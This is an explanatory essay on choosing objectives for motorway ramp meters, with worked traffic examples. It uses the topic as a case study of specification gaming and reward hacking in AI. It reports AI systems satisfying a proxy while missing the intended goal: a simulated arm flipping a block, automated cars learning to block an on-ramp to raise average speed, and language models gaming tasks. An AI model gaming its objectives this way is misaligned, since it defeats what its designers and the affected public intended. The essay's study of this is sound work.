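# Choosing objectives for ramp meters: a case study of specification gaming

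## How ramp meters work and what specification gaming means

A ramp meter is a traffic signal on a motorway entrance ramp. It stops joining cars at a line and releases them one or two at a time, so that traffic already on the motorway keeps moving. The equipment is simple, but choosing its objective is harder. An operator can aim for the greatest traffic flow, the highest speed, the least total delay, an even spread of waiting between drivers, or queues short enough to stay off local streets. A setting that improves one of these can worsen another.

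That choice becomes a public matter when a meter scores well on its stated objective and people still complain, as drivers in Minnesota did before the region-wide shutdown of 2000. The controller may have a broken detector or poor tuning. The objective may leave out something people care about, such as the wait at the red light. Or the complaint may be mistaken, since drivers on the ramp notice the wait but can't see the time the meter saves further down the road. AI researchers face the same problem with trained systems that score well but behave badly, and they call one form of it specification gaming. Ramp metering is a convenient case for studying the problem because some of its control rules fit on one line.

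Ramp meters are common in some large US cities and absent from others. A 2014 map in *Ramp Metering*, a primer from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), shows more than 300 meters each in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Minneapolis-Saint Paul, and none in most of the country's largest metropolitan areas. According to *Ramp meters nationwide*, a page from Minnesota's transportation department (MnDOT), the number of US meters grew from about 1,600 in 1989 to more than 2,300, with at least 33 metropolitan areas using them by the end of 1999. The *Traffic Operations Manual* (2025) from Caltrans, California's transportation department, lists the metering software that nine of the department's districts use. Other states are still adding meters. Maryland announced that signals on 16 northbound ramps of Interstate 270 would go into full operation on 24 February 2026, according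 to The MoCo Show's *Traffic Alert*, and CDOT's *Coordinated Adaptive Ramp Meter Pilot* describes a Colorado trial of meters on Interstate 25 that adjust their timing in real time.

### The road, the ramp and the detectors

Traffic engineers call the through lanes of a motorway the mainline. The bottleneck is the place where demand first exceeds the road's capacity. It often lies just after an on-ramp, where cars from the ramp have to fit into lanes that mainline traffic is already using. The metering rate is the number of vehicles per hour that the signal releases. At 600 vehicles an hour, one car leaves the stop line every six seconds.

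A ramp meter gets most of its information from detectors, typically loops of wire in the road surface that register a vehicle above them. In the layout that FHWA describes, one loop about a car's length before the stop line detects a waiting car, and another just past the line detects when the car has gone. Other loops cover each lane of the mainline, and a queue detector near the entrance to the ramp detects when the line of cars is about to reach the local street. All the detectors send signals to a controller in a roadside cabinet.

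A ramp's storage is the number of cars that can wait between the stop line and the street. It is often small. Ramps in Seattle averaged about 750 feet when consultants surveyed them for Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation*, the study that came out of Minnesota's shutdown. At 25 feet per waiting car, that is room for 30 cars in single file. When a queue outgrows the ramp and blocks the street behind it, engineers call this spillback, and it delays people who may not be heading for the motorway.

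### Why holding cars back can save time

Cars tend to reach an on-ramp in bunches, or platoons. When ten of them merge together, drivers on the mainline brake to let them in, the drivers behind brake harder, and on a nearly full road this causes stop-and-go traffic and rear-end collisions. A meter breaks the platoon into single cars with gaps between them. Seattle's engineers told Cambridge Systematics that meters cut potential conflicts at merges, including near misses, by about 30 to 60 per cent. Ramp drivers don't wait long if cars arrive more slowly than the meter can release them, because the signal then only spaces them out.

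Ramp meters can help prevent the capacity drop. When a queue forms at a bottleneck, the flow out of it falls below the maximum it can carry in free-moving traffic, and stays lower until the queue clears. *Review of Road Traffic Control Strategies* (Papageorgiou, Diakaki and colleagues, 2003) puts the loss at about 5 to 10 per cent. The motorway therefore loses part of its capacity when demand is greatest.

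*On-Ramp Metering Experiments to Increase Freeway Merge Capacity* (Cassidy and Rudjanakanoknad, 2005) traced the mechanism on video at a merge in San Diego. Cars first piled up in the lane next to the ramp. Once about 16 had gathered on the observed stretch, drivers began swerving into the other lanes to get around them, which slowed those lanes too. At 6:16 on one October morning in 2003, the flow out of the merge fell from 9,600 vehicles an hour to 8,700. Five minutes later, the researchers began cutting the ramp's metering rate, in short spells, from 740 vehicles an hour to 400. By 6:33 the mainline queue had cleared from the merge. At 6:37 they restored the old rate, and the outflow returned to 9,600.

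The recovery lasted four minutes before the drop came back. Recoveries lasted longer on other days, but never more than 13 minutes in that first round of trials. A later, automated version ran on only three mornings, and a queue from further downstream spoiled one of them. On the other two, the line on the ramp grew so long that the team had to let cars through faster before the mainline had cleared. The experiments are good evidence that metering can reverse a capacity drop, but weaker evidence about how long a real ramp can sustain the recovery.

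Suppose a bottleneck can carry 6,000 vehicles an hour, and 5,400 arrive on the mainline and 1,800 on the ramp, 20 per cent more than it can carry. Without a meter, a queue forms, a capacity drop of 5 per cent cuts the outflow to 5,700, and the number of waiting vehicles grows by 1,500 an hour. With a meter that releases 600 vehicles an hour, the mainline stays clear, the outflow holds at 6,000, and the number of waiting vehicles grows by 1,200 an hour. The meter therefore reduces waiting by a fifth. This matches the formula that Papageorgiou and colleagues derive in their review, in which the saving equals the capacity recovered (here 300) divided by the rate at which the unmetered queue would have grown (1,500).

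But the meter also changes where the cars wait, from mostly on the mainline to entirely on the ramp. The 1,200 cars collect at 20 a minute, so a ramp of Seattle's average length would fill in a minute and a half. The full saving requires a ramp that can hold the whole queue, and no ramp could hold that many cars. Real peaks are usually shorter and less severe, but in general metering reduces the total delay, which is the time all vehicles lose compared with free-flowing traffic, and shifts what remains from drivers already on the motorway to drivers trying to join it.

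Ramp metering also saves time by keeping exits clear. A mainline queue can stretch back past earlier exits and delay drivers who want to leave before the bottleneck. Keeping the queue off the mainline lets them leave, and the review shows that this reduces total time even where the bottleneck loses no capacity.

### The ALINEA rule

The simplest meters run at fixed rates by time of day. Others respond to traffic, and the best-known rule for doing so is ALINEA. Papageorgiou, Hadj-Salem and Blosseville described it in *ALINEA*, published in 1991 after trials on the Boulevard Périphérique in Paris. They compare it to household heating. One way to keep a house at 20 degrees is to measure the temperature outside and calculate how much heat the house should need. A more robust way is to measure the temperature inside and adjust the heating until it is right. ALINEA applies the second method to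 a motorway.

The quantity it holds steady is occupancy, the percentage of time that a vehicle is over a detector. An occupancy of 29 per cent means that the detector has a vehicle above it for a little over 17 seconds in each minute. Occupancy stands in for density, the number of vehicles per kilometre, which is awkward to measure directly. A count of passing cars would be a poor substitute, because an uncrowded road and a jammed one can show the same count. At regular intervals, for example every minute, the controller computes

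new rate = old rate + gain × (target occupancy − measured occupancy)

The gain sets how strongly the meter reacts. In Paris the researchers found that 70 vehicles an hour for each percentage point worked well, with a target of 29 per cent and a detector 40 metres downstream of the ramp. Suppose the meter is releasing 900 cars an hour, one every four seconds, and the measured occupancy is 33 per cent. The traffic is four points too dense, so the new rate is

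900 + 70 × (29 − 33) = 620 vehicles an hour

or one car about every six seconds. If occupancy then falls to 27 per cent, the next update adds 140 and the rate rises to 760.

Suppose cars keep arriving at the ramp at 900 an hour. While the meter releases 620 an hour, the line grows by between four and five cars a minute. The formula has no term for the ramp queue, so it gives the same next rate whether three cars are waiting or sixty.

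Papageorgiou and colleagues anticipated this and provided "override tactics" to keep the queue out of surface traffic, which they used in Paris. The override is separate from the formula. It replaces the calculated rate with another, and the calculation then resumes from the number of cars that actually entered. The signal a driver sees therefore depends on both a rule about the mainline and a separate exception for the ramp, and the quality of the exception depends on whoever installs it.

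In a six-month comparison on one Paris ramp, ALINEA did better than rival strategies on the measures its designers chose, preventing congestion and raising traffic flow. Those measures can miss spillback, as a recent simulation shows. *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mehamlia, Farhi and Bouali, 2026) reports 50 one-hour scenarios on a model motorway with a single-lane ramp. Compared with no metering, ALINEA cut total travel time by 27 per cent, but it also raised the average duration of spillback from about 1.5 seconds per run to 456 seconds, or more than seven minutes.

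The same study gives a reason to think that faster traffic doesn't require those seven minutes of spillback. A controller that the researchers trained with an explicit penalty for long ramp queues had a lower total travel time than ALINEA and only 69 seconds of spillback. It also had much richer information about the traffic, so the penalty cannot account for all of the improvement, and the result comes from one simulated ramp. Still, it suggests that the conflict between faster traffic and short ramp queues comes partly from what a rule leaves out, not only from the road itself.

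### Objectives, constraints and measures

An objective is the quantity that an operator tries to maximize or minimize. Caltrans says its meters exist to "maximize throughput of the freeway mainline lanes", where throughput means the number of vehicles that pass a given point per hour. By contrast, Washington State's WSDOT tells the public in *Ramp meters* that its meters are meant to reduce collisions and shorten travel times.

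A constraint is a limit that must hold even when breaking it would improve the objective, such as a rule that the ramp queue must never reach the local street. Mehamlia and colleagues instead use a penalty, subtracting a large amount from their controller's score when the ramp is nearly full. They point out that this discourages spillback but doesn't rule it out, since a big enough gain in mainline speed could still outweigh the penalty.

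A performance measure is a number that people use afterwards to judge the result, such as the average wait on the ramp, whether or not the controller ever used it. Evaluators have not always looked at ramp waits. Cambridge Systematics compares 18 sets of results from different places in a table, where 14 include a figure for motorway travel time and six include one for ramp delay. When ramp delay is left out, a system can look successful for years while the people on its ramps grow angrier.

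### Proxy rewards and true rewards

The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score, called the reward. The true reward is the score that would capture everything wanted by the designers or the people they answer to. Usually nobody can write it down, so designers use a proxy reward, a measurable score that they hope will rise and fall with the true reward. For a road, the proxy might be the average speed of vehicles, while the total time everyone spends travelling might be the true reward, or at least closer to it.

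ALINEA relies on a chain of proxies, which is not bad in itself. Riehl, Alami Badissi and colleagues (2026), in *C-EQ-ALINEA*, call occupancy a proxy for density. Density is in turn a proxy for a mainline running at capacity, which is a proxy for little total delay, which is a proxy for whatever the public wants from its roads. The earlier links depend on physics and are fairly reliable. Complaints come from the last link, between total delay and what the public wants.

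*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a two-part definition of what makes a proxy go wrong, with traffic as one of its examples. Both parts depend on a base policy, the ordinary behaviour to which an optimised system is compared. In the paper's traffic simulation, the base policy is a standard model of human driving.

A score counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy. Average speed qualifies because, in ordinary human traffic, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. This condition excludes scores that were never sensible. A system that produced long traffic jams because its designer rewarded them would not be exploiting a flaw in a reasonable measure.

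The other part sets a threshold for failure. Write J(p, R) for the average true reward R that a policy p collects over time, with later rewards counting for less. Let b be the base policy and p the policy that results from optimising the proxy. Reward hacking has occurred when

J(p, R) < J(b, R)

A system has hacked a proxy when optimising the proxy leaves things worse, by the true standard, than ordinary behaviour would have. The proxy correlates with the true standard in the situations that ordinary driving produces, but the optimised system reaches situations where the correlation fails. This happened with average speed as the proxy in simulations where automated cars learned to block an on-ramp. A system that beats the base policy by less than its designers hoped has not hacked the proxy.

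### Specification gaming

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. A traffic example would be a ramp meter whose written target covers only mainline speed, and which empties the mainline by letting hardly anyone on to it.

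The term spread through a public list of such cases that Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, started in April 2018 with 30 entries. She meant it for behaviour that is clearly a hack rather than just a poor solution. The underlying idea is older. Economists know it as Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

Usage has since shifted a little. Many researchers use "reward hacking" for what a system learns during training, while *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) studies specification gaming by language models carrying out tasks after release. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) separate cases where the reward was underspecified from cases where the designers had a constraint in mind but never stated it. Both problems can arise with ramp meters. An objective that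 counts only mainline traffic underspecifies the reward, and an operator who assumes that queues will stay off local streets, without saying so, has left out a constraint.

The obvious fix is to add the constraint. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) tests such a fix in a toy environment built with a known gap between proxy and true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty, because someone still has to think of the right ones. I see no answer to that objection for ramps either. A limit on queue length protects the local street, but a driver can still wait twenty minutes in a queue of permitted length.

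Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm, which did what its designers asked. Their "specification" includes the training environment as well as the reward. By the same reasoning, a ramp meter's specification is the whole installed system, including its limits and overrides, so the missing queue term in ALINEA is a defect only if nothing else in the system handles queues. Krakovna and colleagues also concede that no objective test separates an undesirable exploit from a welcome surprise.

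The two definitions can give different answers for the same ramp. In the simulation by Mehamlia and colleagues, total travel time was lower with ALINEA than without metering. If total travel time is the true reward, no reward hacking took place, however long the spillback lasted. If the true reward also includes clear local streets, the answer depends on how many minutes of blocked street one would accept for a 27 per cent cut in travel time, which traffic data cannot determine.

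## Throughput, mainline speed and total delay as objectives

Operators usually judge a ramp meter by how many vehicles the motorway carries, how fast they move, or how much time everyone loses. A Federal Highway Administration page lists both increased throughput and increased speeds among the advantages of metering. In unmetered traffic, the three measures mostly improve or worsen together, because a queue at a bottleneck lowers the flow, slows the cars and delays drivers. A meter can improve one without improving the others, because it controls which cars reach the measured stretch of road.

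### What each objective counts

Throughput can refer to a single point on the road or to everything that leaves a stated network:

throughput = vehicles passing ÷ hours of counting

Throughput counts each vehicle once, however long it took to arrive. The result depends on where the counter is, because a count at the bottleneck includes cars from the ramp and a count just upstream of the merge does not.

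Related quantities go by similar names. Jacquet (2008), in *Freeway Traffic Management Using Linear Programming*, lists vehicle-miles travelled as a standard measure of road performance. This measure counts a long trip more than a short one. *A Compartmental Model for Traffic Networks and its Dynamical Behavior* (2014) defines network throughput as a sum of flows at equilibrium, when demand is constant and traffic has settled into a steady pattern. It proves that some metering plan maximizes this throughput. But rush-hour traffic is not at equilibrium, and a steady-state measure cannot show how soon people get home.

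Mainline speed is the average speed of traffic on the through lanes:

mainline speed = vehicle-miles driven on the mainline ÷ vehicle-hours spent on the mainline

Mainline speed leaves out the ramp, the local streets and the number of people the road serves, so a nearly empty motorway scores very well.

Total delay counts waits on ramps as well as time lost on the mainline. Sixty cars that queue for one minute lose one vehicle-hour between them, so the total comes from adding up the queues over time:

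total delay = sum over all time steps of (vehicles queuing on the mainline + vehicles queuing on ramps) × length of a step

Total delay gives every minute lost by a vehicle the same weight. A full bus counts the same as a car with one person in it, and ten minutes lost by one driver count the same as one minute lost by each of ten drivers.

Researchers more often report total travel time or total time spent, which include driving time as well as delay. According to *sumoITScontrol* (2026), a collection of traffic controllers for simulations, total travel time is a common measure of efficiency in ramp metering. Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Model Predictive Control for Highway Ramp Metering*, calculate total time spent by multiplying the length of each time step by the number of vehicles on the mainline and in the ramp queues. They train a controller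 to reduce it, and also penalize abrupt changes in the metering rate and queues above a set length.

If the same vehicles make the same trips, their free-flow driving time is constant, so total time spent and total delay fall by the same number of hours, but the percentages can be very different. In the simulation by Mehamlia and colleagues, ALINEA cut total travel time by 27 per cent and time lost by 50 per cent, from about 94 vehicle-hours per run to 47.

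### A worked example

Suppose a bottleneck just past an on-ramp can carry 4,000 vehicles an hour, or 3,800 once a queue has formed. In the first hour, 3,600 vehicles arrive on the mainline and 600 on the ramp. After that, arrivals fall to 2,400 an hour on the mainline and 200 on the ramp. Without a meter, vehicles from the ramp merge without delay, so any queue forms on the mainline. With a meter, the ramp can release at most 1,000 vehicles an hour. For simplicity, assume that capacity drops as soon as the bottleneck is overloaded and that the ramp has room for any queue, although real ramps have limited space.

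Without metering, 4,200 vehicles arrive in the peak hour and 3,800 get through the bottleneck. The queue grows steadily from zero to 400, so it averages 200 vehicles and causes 200 vehicle-hours of delay. After the peak, arrivals fall to 2,600 an hour while the bottleneck still discharges 3,800. The queue shrinks by 1,200 an hour and disappears after 20 minutes, which adds another 67 vehicle-hours. The total delay is about 267 vehicle-hours, all of it on the mainline.

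If the meter admits 400 vehicles an hour during the peak, these and the 3,600 on the mainline exactly use the capacity of 4,000, and traffic flow does not break down. The ramp queue grows to 200 cars by the end of the hour, causing 100 vehicle-hours of delay. The ramp then releases 1,000 vehicles an hour while 200 arrive, so the queue clears in 15 minutes and adds another 25 vehicle-hours. The total delay is 125 vehicle-hours, all of it on the ramp.

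Finally, suppose the operator closes the ramp for the peak hour. By the end of the hour, 600 cars are waiting and have lost a total of 300 vehicle-hours. Clearing the queue at 800 cars an hour takes 45 minutes and adds another 225 vehicle-hours, which brings the total delay to 525.

The table compares the three policies. The speeds are for all vehicles that arrive in the first two hours, assuming each drives five miles and travels at 60 miles an hour when nothing is in the way.

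| | No metering | 400 an hour admitted | Ramp closed for the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck flow in the peak hour (vehicles) | 3,800 | 4,000 | 3,600 |
| Delay on the mainline (vehicle-hours) | 267 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay on the ramp (vehicle-hours) | 0 | 125 | 525 |
| Total delay (vehicle-hours) | 267 | 125 | 525 |
| Mainline speed (mph) | 41 | 60 | 60 |
| Speed with ramp waits included (mph) | 41 | 49 | 31 |

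Throughput and total delay both rank metering first and closure last. Mainline speed is the same for both in this example, but in real traffic it would probably favour closure. *Freeway traffic management and control* (Hegyi, Bellemans and De Schutter, 2009) explains that average speed falls somewhat as a road fills up, even before the flow reaches capacity. The 3,600 vehicles on the road under closure would therefore go a little faster than the 4,000 under metering. An objective of mainline speed alone never penalises closing the ramp, however many cars wait at the red light.

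The last row shows that a small change to the formula corrects this. In trials at the Brançion ramp in Paris, summarised in a 2003 review by Papageorgiou and colleagues, the evaluators calculated mean speed as total distance divided by total time, including time spent waiting on the ramp. Closure ranks last by that measure. When the trips are fixed, the total distance is fixed too, so maximising mean speed also minimises total delay. An operator can safely aim for speed if the measured time starts when a car joins the back of the ramp queue.

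Throughput has a similar weakness to mainline speed. A counter just upstream of the merge would record 3,200 vehicles in the peak hour without metering and 3,600 with either metering or closure, so it would not show the harm of closure. A counter at the bottleneck that ran for two hours would record 6,800 vehicles under every policy, because everyone gets through within that time. Throughput ranks the policies correctly here only when the counter is at or beyond the merge and the count covers only the peak hour.

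The advantage of metering in this example comes almost entirely from the capacity drop. Hegyi and colleagues report that the flow out of a queue at an ordinary bottleneck is between 85 and 100 per cent of capacity. At 85 per cent, the unmetered delay would be 800 vehicle-hours instead of 267. At 100 per cent it would be 114, slightly less than the 125 with metering, because the metered ramp takes longer to empty after the peak than the mainline would. The delay is the same with and without metering when the drop is a little under half of one per cent.

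In a more detailed simulation, metering also replaces a long queue with a shorter one. In *A combined first and second order model for a junction* (2019), more than 300 cars queue on the mainline when the ramp has no meter. With the metering rates that minimise total travel time, the mainline queue disappears and more than 100 cars queue on the ramp instead. Metering saves time because more cars per hour leave the system until demand falls after two hours.

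### Why getting cars out early saves time

Papageorgiou and colleagues make the best case for throughput near the start of their review. Zhang and Levinson (2004), in *Optimal freeway ramp control without origin–destination information*, trace the argument's formula to a book Papageorgiou published in 1983. The argument relies on only one fact about traffic, which is that cars do not appear or vanish inside the network.

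Divide the period into T equal steps. At the start of step t, the number of vehicles in the network is

N(t) = vehicles present at the outset + arrivals before step t − exits before step t

During each time step, every vehicle in the network adds one step length to the total time spent, so the total is the sum of N(t) over all steps, multiplied by the step length. The operator cannot change the initial number of vehicles or, if demand is fixed, the arrivals. The operator can therefore influence only the exits, and total time is lowest when the number of exits before step t, summed over all steps, is highest.

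A vehicle that leaves in step t appears in that sum once for each later step, which is T − t times. Minimising total time spent is therefore the same as maximising

sum over all steps of (T − t) × exits in step t

The operator should get as many vehicles out as possible, as early as possible. If any car leaves ten minutes sooner, total delay falls by ten minutes, wherever that car would have waited. On this argument, an engineer who pursues throughput also saves drivers time, including those on the ramp.

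The worked example shows this. Weighting each exit in the first two hours by the hours remaining, so that a vehicle leaving after half an hour counts 1.5, gives totals of about 7,333 without metering, 7,475 with it and 7,075 with the ramp closed. Arrivals weighted in the same way total 7,600 under every policy. Subtracting the weighted exits from the weighted arrivals gives 267, 125 and 525, the total delays in the table. The weights are essential because the unweighted exit count is 6,800 under all three policies.

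The exact weights matter less when one policy stays ahead throughout. In the example, metering has let through at least as many vehicles as either alternative at every moment, so any weights that favour early exits would rank it first. *Sufficient Optimality Conditions for Distributed, Non-Predictive Ramp Metering* (2016) proves a general version of this result for one standard model of traffic flow. If a policy maximises cumulative flow at every place and every step, it also minimises total time spent on the mainline and the ramps. Such a policy may not exist, and the paper attributes most of the difficulty to fixed limits on the metering rate. The example's cap of 1,000 an hour is such a limit, and it is why metering would lose slightly if there were no capacity drop.

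The equivalence holds only under three conditions, which are easy to overlook when people use "throughput" loosely. Demand must stay the same whatever the meter does. The network must include the ramps and the cars waiting on them. The count must cover every exit, so that a car that leaves before the bottleneck counts as much as one that passes through it.

### Leaving out the ramp queue

If the operator draws the network boundary at the stop line, a car "arrives" only when the meter releases it, so the meter controls arrivals and demand is no longer fixed. The operator can then reduce the total time inside the boundary by letting fewer cars in. In the worked example, recorded delay falls from 267 vehicle-hours to zero whether the ramp is metered or closed.

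Judging ramp-metering rules by mainline travel time alone can reverse their ranking, as a simulation by Zhang and Levinson shows. They modelled 20 kilometres of Trunk Highway 169 near Minneapolis, using traffic data from an afternoon in March 2000. Total travel time was 6,929 vehicle-hours without metering, 6,412 with the rule that Minnesota used and 6,240 with a rule of their own. These totals include ramp delay, which was 661 vehicle-hours with Minnesota's rule and 401 with theirs. Subtracting it leaves 5,751 vehicle-hours on the mainline for Minnesota's rule and 5,839 for theirs. Minnesota's rule therefore looks better on the mainline, even though its total travel time was 172 vehicle-hours higher.

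In the following field studies, too, measuring only the mainline would have made ramp meters look better than they were. Bielefeldt, Ben Shabat and colleagues found in *EURAMP (European Ramp Metering Project). Deliverable 6.3* that metering improved travel times in Paris and Tel Aviv, but that ramp delays in Utrecht outweighed the time saved. CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, lists the Utrecht result among the project's main lessons, as a warning against metering too harshly. Levinson and Zhang (2004), in *Evaluating Effectiveness of Ramp Meters*, concluded from Minnesota data that metering generally helps the mainline but may not shorten whole trips once ramp delay is included.

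Designers of learning controllers can use mainline speed as an objective if they also penalize the ramp queue. Mehamlia and colleagues trained a controller that earns reward for speed at the merge, upstream and downstream, and loses reward when the mainline is crowded. The reward does not include total travel time, which is the main result they report. Only two other terms penalize holding cars back, one for the length of the ramp queue and one for a nearly full ramp. The controller also cannot close the ramp, since its shortest green light lasts five seconds.

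### Drivers who change their route or hour

Drivers who see a long ramp queue may take local streets instead. Suppose that in the worked example the operator closes the ramp and all 600 peak-hour drivers take local streets. Nobody waits on the ramp, the mainline flows freely, and the total delay recorded on the motorway is zero. Closure now has the best delay figure of the three policies, although its peak-hour throughput is still the lowest, at 3,600. The two objectives rank closure differently because the 600 drivers have left the system that the operator measures. The motorway's figures leave out their extra time on local streets and any delay they cause to people already there.

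Papageorgiou and colleagues argue that diversion need not do lasting harm. Metering may push some drivers on to local streets at the start of the rush hour, but a motorway that stays clear carries more vehicles and later draws drivers away from those streets. They cite a field evaluation in the Paris ring road corridor that found benefits on both the motorway and nearby roads. This supports their argument for corridors with a well-run meter, where the capacity gained is large enough to attract drivers back. Closing the ramp in the worked example gains no such capacity. When drivers change routes, a fair comparison of policies also has to count time on local streets.

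Changes in departure time cause a different problem. Shen and Zhang (2010), in *System-wide Ramp Metering as a Policy Tool to Induce Efficient Travel*, model commuters who all want to pass one bottleneck by the same time. Nobody may be late, and arriving a minute early costs some fraction of a minute in a queue. Each driver picks the departure time with the lowest combined cost. The pattern settles when no driver can gain by leaving at another time, and every driver's cost is then

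cost = fraction × number of drivers ÷ capacity

With 8,000 drivers, a capacity of 4,000 an hour and a fraction of one half, the first driver arrives two hours early without queuing, which is as bad as queuing for an hour. The last driver queues for an hour and arrives exactly on time. Everyone in between has a mix of queuing and early arrival that is also as bad as queuing for an hour.

Suppose 6,000 of these drivers use one ramp and 2,000 use another, and the meters are set in proportion, at 3,000 and 1,000 vehicles an hour. The queue on the motorway disappears, but drivers choose their departure times as before, so the same queue forms on the ramps instead and everyone's cost is still one hour. *Queue replacement principle for corridor problems with heterogeneous commuters* (2022) finds the same pattern on a road with several bottlenecks. When meters remove every queue from the motorway,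 the wait at each ramp equals the sum of the waits its drivers would have had at the downstream bottlenecks.

Shen and Zhang show that a less obvious plan does help. The larger ramp uses the full 4,000 vehicles an hour for the first hour, then each ramp gets 2,000. Drivers from the smaller ramp can all arrive in the last hour, which halves their time penalty to 30 minutes, while the penalty for other drivers stays at one hour. Total queuing falls from 4,000 vehicle-hours to 3,000. Yet the bottleneck discharges 4,000 vehicles an hour for two hours under every plan, so throughput and the value of the weighted exit formula don't change. The equivalence fails because metering changes the times at which people arrive.

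Their model has no capacity drop, so it leaves out the main benefit of metering in the worked example. Adding one suggests that the fixed-demand figures are optimistic. If proportional metering raised the capacity from 3,800 to 4,000, each driver's cost would fall by 5 per cent under the cost formula. With fixed demand, the same recovery of capacity cut the total delay by 53 per cent. The saving is smaller in their model because drivers who find a shorter queue move their trips closer to the popular time, until the queue has largely grown back. Real commuters are less flexible than the ones in the model, so the true saving probably lies between the two, nearer to the fixed-demand figure on the first day of metering than after a year.

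### When the mainline queue blocks exits

The worked example has no exit before the bottleneck, but most motorways have several. Metering saves time by keeping these exits clear, which strengthens the case for it. This saving is also why the equivalence argument has to count off-ramps.

Papageorgiou and colleagues give a formula for this saving where there is no capacity drop. Suppose that without metering the queue covers an exit just before the on-ramp. The formula then implies that the proportion of waiting that metering removes equals the share of mainline drivers who use that exit. If one mainline driver in ten leaves there, metering cuts the waiting by a tenth, even though the bottleneck carries no more vehicles. The saving is larger when the queue covers several exits.

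When the queue blocks an exit, it adds to the delay caused by the capacity drop. Suppose the worked example has an exit just upstream of the merge that a tenth of the approaching traffic uses, with enough extra cars to keep the flow towards the bottleneck the same. Without metering, the queue now includes drivers bound for the exit, and the total delay rises from 267 vehicle-hours to 296, of which about 30 fall on people who never reach the bottleneck. With metering, the total is still 125. A counter at the bottleneck would not register this added benefit of metering, because the flow there is the same with or without the exit.

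Metering can save a lot of time on a long road with many exits. A 2003 review by Papageorgiou and colleagues reports a simulation of a four-hour morning peak on the Amsterdam ring road, covering a 32-kilometre route with 21 on-ramps and 20 off-ramps. Without metering, congestion blocked almost half of the off-ramps. With optimal metering, the congestion disappeared and total time spent, including ramp waits, fell by 43.5 per cent. That figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. This type of controller needs predictions of demand for the hours ahead, and nobody had yet installed one on a real road when the review appeared.

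Exits also affect which ramps an operator should meter. Zhang and Levinson give an example in which 4,000 vehicles an hour approach on the mainline and 1,000 wait to join at each of two ramps. A tenth of the traffic leaves at an exit after the first ramp, and a fifth leaves at another after the second. If both ramps admit everyone, 4,400 vehicles an hour reach a final section that can carry only 4,000. Holding back 500 an hour at the second ramp prevents this, and 5,500 vehicles an hour then leave the system through the two exits and the final section. Preventing it at the first ramp requires holding back about 556, and only 5,444 leave, because some of the cars held there would have taken the first exit and never reached the crowded section.

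The most efficient rule is therefore to meter the ramps closest to the bottleneck and meter the others as little as possible. This rule makes a few drivers wait so that everyone else can drive freely. Zhang and Levinson tested it on Trunk Highway 169 and describe it as both the most efficient strategy and the least equitable.

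## Fairness between drivers as an objective

Total delay is the same no matter which drivers wait, so an operator who cares how the waiting is shared needs another objective, which engineers call equity. Equity is harder to define than speed or flow because it depends on which drivers the operator compares and what counts as an even share.

### Which drivers to compare

Research on ramp meters distinguishes two kinds of equity. Spatial equity is how evenly delay falls on drivers who use different ramps at the same time. Temporal equity is how evenly it falls on drivers who use the same ramp at different times. Khoo's *Dynamic penalty function approach for ramp metering with equity constraints* describes perfect equity as no difference between drivers, wherever and whenever they join the freeway.

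Metering in the worked example creates both temporal and spatial inequity. The temporal inequity is between drivers who reach the ramp at different times. A driver who arrives as the peak begins does not wait, one who arrives 40 minutes later waits 20 minutes, and one who arrives 75 minutes after the start does not wait. The spatial inequity is between these drivers and those already on the mainline, who joined at ramps further back and pass the merge without delay throughout the peak.

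Neither kind of fairness concerns who the drivers are. Economists use the term vertical equity for how burdens are divided between richer and poorer people. Meters that produced equal waits at every ramp could still be hardest on people who cannot choose their working hours. Detectors don't record drivers' incomes, so researchers who study this have to estimate who uses which ramp.

Fairness between places is a separate matter. According to Cambridge Systematics, Detroit meters the ramps near the city centre only in the off-peak direction, for equity reasons. City residents travelling in the peak direction therefore don't wait at a red light while suburban commuters drive past. This might well score as unequal treatment on a measure of spatial equity for the whole motorway, because meters run on only some ramps.

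### Measures of fairness

The simplest measure is average delay, which is total delay divided by the number of drivers. When the number of drivers is fixed, it ranks policies exactly as total delay does, so it doesn't show how delay is distributed among drivers. Worst-case delay is the longest wait for any driver. Researchers often use the highest average delay at any ramp instead, but an average can hide a few very long waits.

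The Gini coefficient, which economists devised to measure inequality of incomes, summarises the whole distribution:

Gini coefficient = sum of the differences between all pairs of delays ÷ (number of delays² × average delay)

If three ramps have average waits of 2, 4 and 12 minutes, the differences between pairs of ramps are 2, 8 and 10, which add up to 20. The average wait is 6 minutes, so the Gini coefficient is 20 ÷ (9 × 6), or 0.37. Zero means everyone loses the same amount of time, and a value near 1 means a few people bear nearly all the delay.

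The Gini coefficient stays the same if every driver's wait doubles, so it is a poor objective on its own. A metering plan that Shen and Zhang devised for two ramps halved the time penalty for drivers from the smaller ramp and left everyone else's unchanged, but it raised the coefficient from zero to about 0.11. An operator who cared only about the coefficient would reject the plan. *Efficiency and Equity Performance of a Coordinated Ramp Metering Algorithm* (Li, Ranjitkar and Zhao, 2016) avoids this problem by combining the coefficient with total travel time in one index, with a weight on each.

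Khoo uses a simpler ratio, the smallest average delay at any ramp in a group divided by the largest, so 1 means perfect equality. She sets a target of 1 and penalizes the controller for missing it. In her test on a simulated network with 21 on-ramps, the ratios stayed low.

Finally, one can count winners and losers. This requires two policies, because a driver is better or worse off under one policy only relative to another.

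### The worked example, driver by driver

The table applies these measures to the 6,800 drivers who arrive in the first two hours of the worked example.

| | No metering | 400 an hour admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Total delay (vehicle-hours) | 267 | 125 |
| Average delay, all drivers (minutes) | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Average delay, mainline drivers who meet a queue (minutes) | 3.6 | 0 |
| Average delay, ramp drivers who meet a queue (minutes) | 0 | 11.5 |
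| Longest delay (minutes) | 6.7 | 20 |
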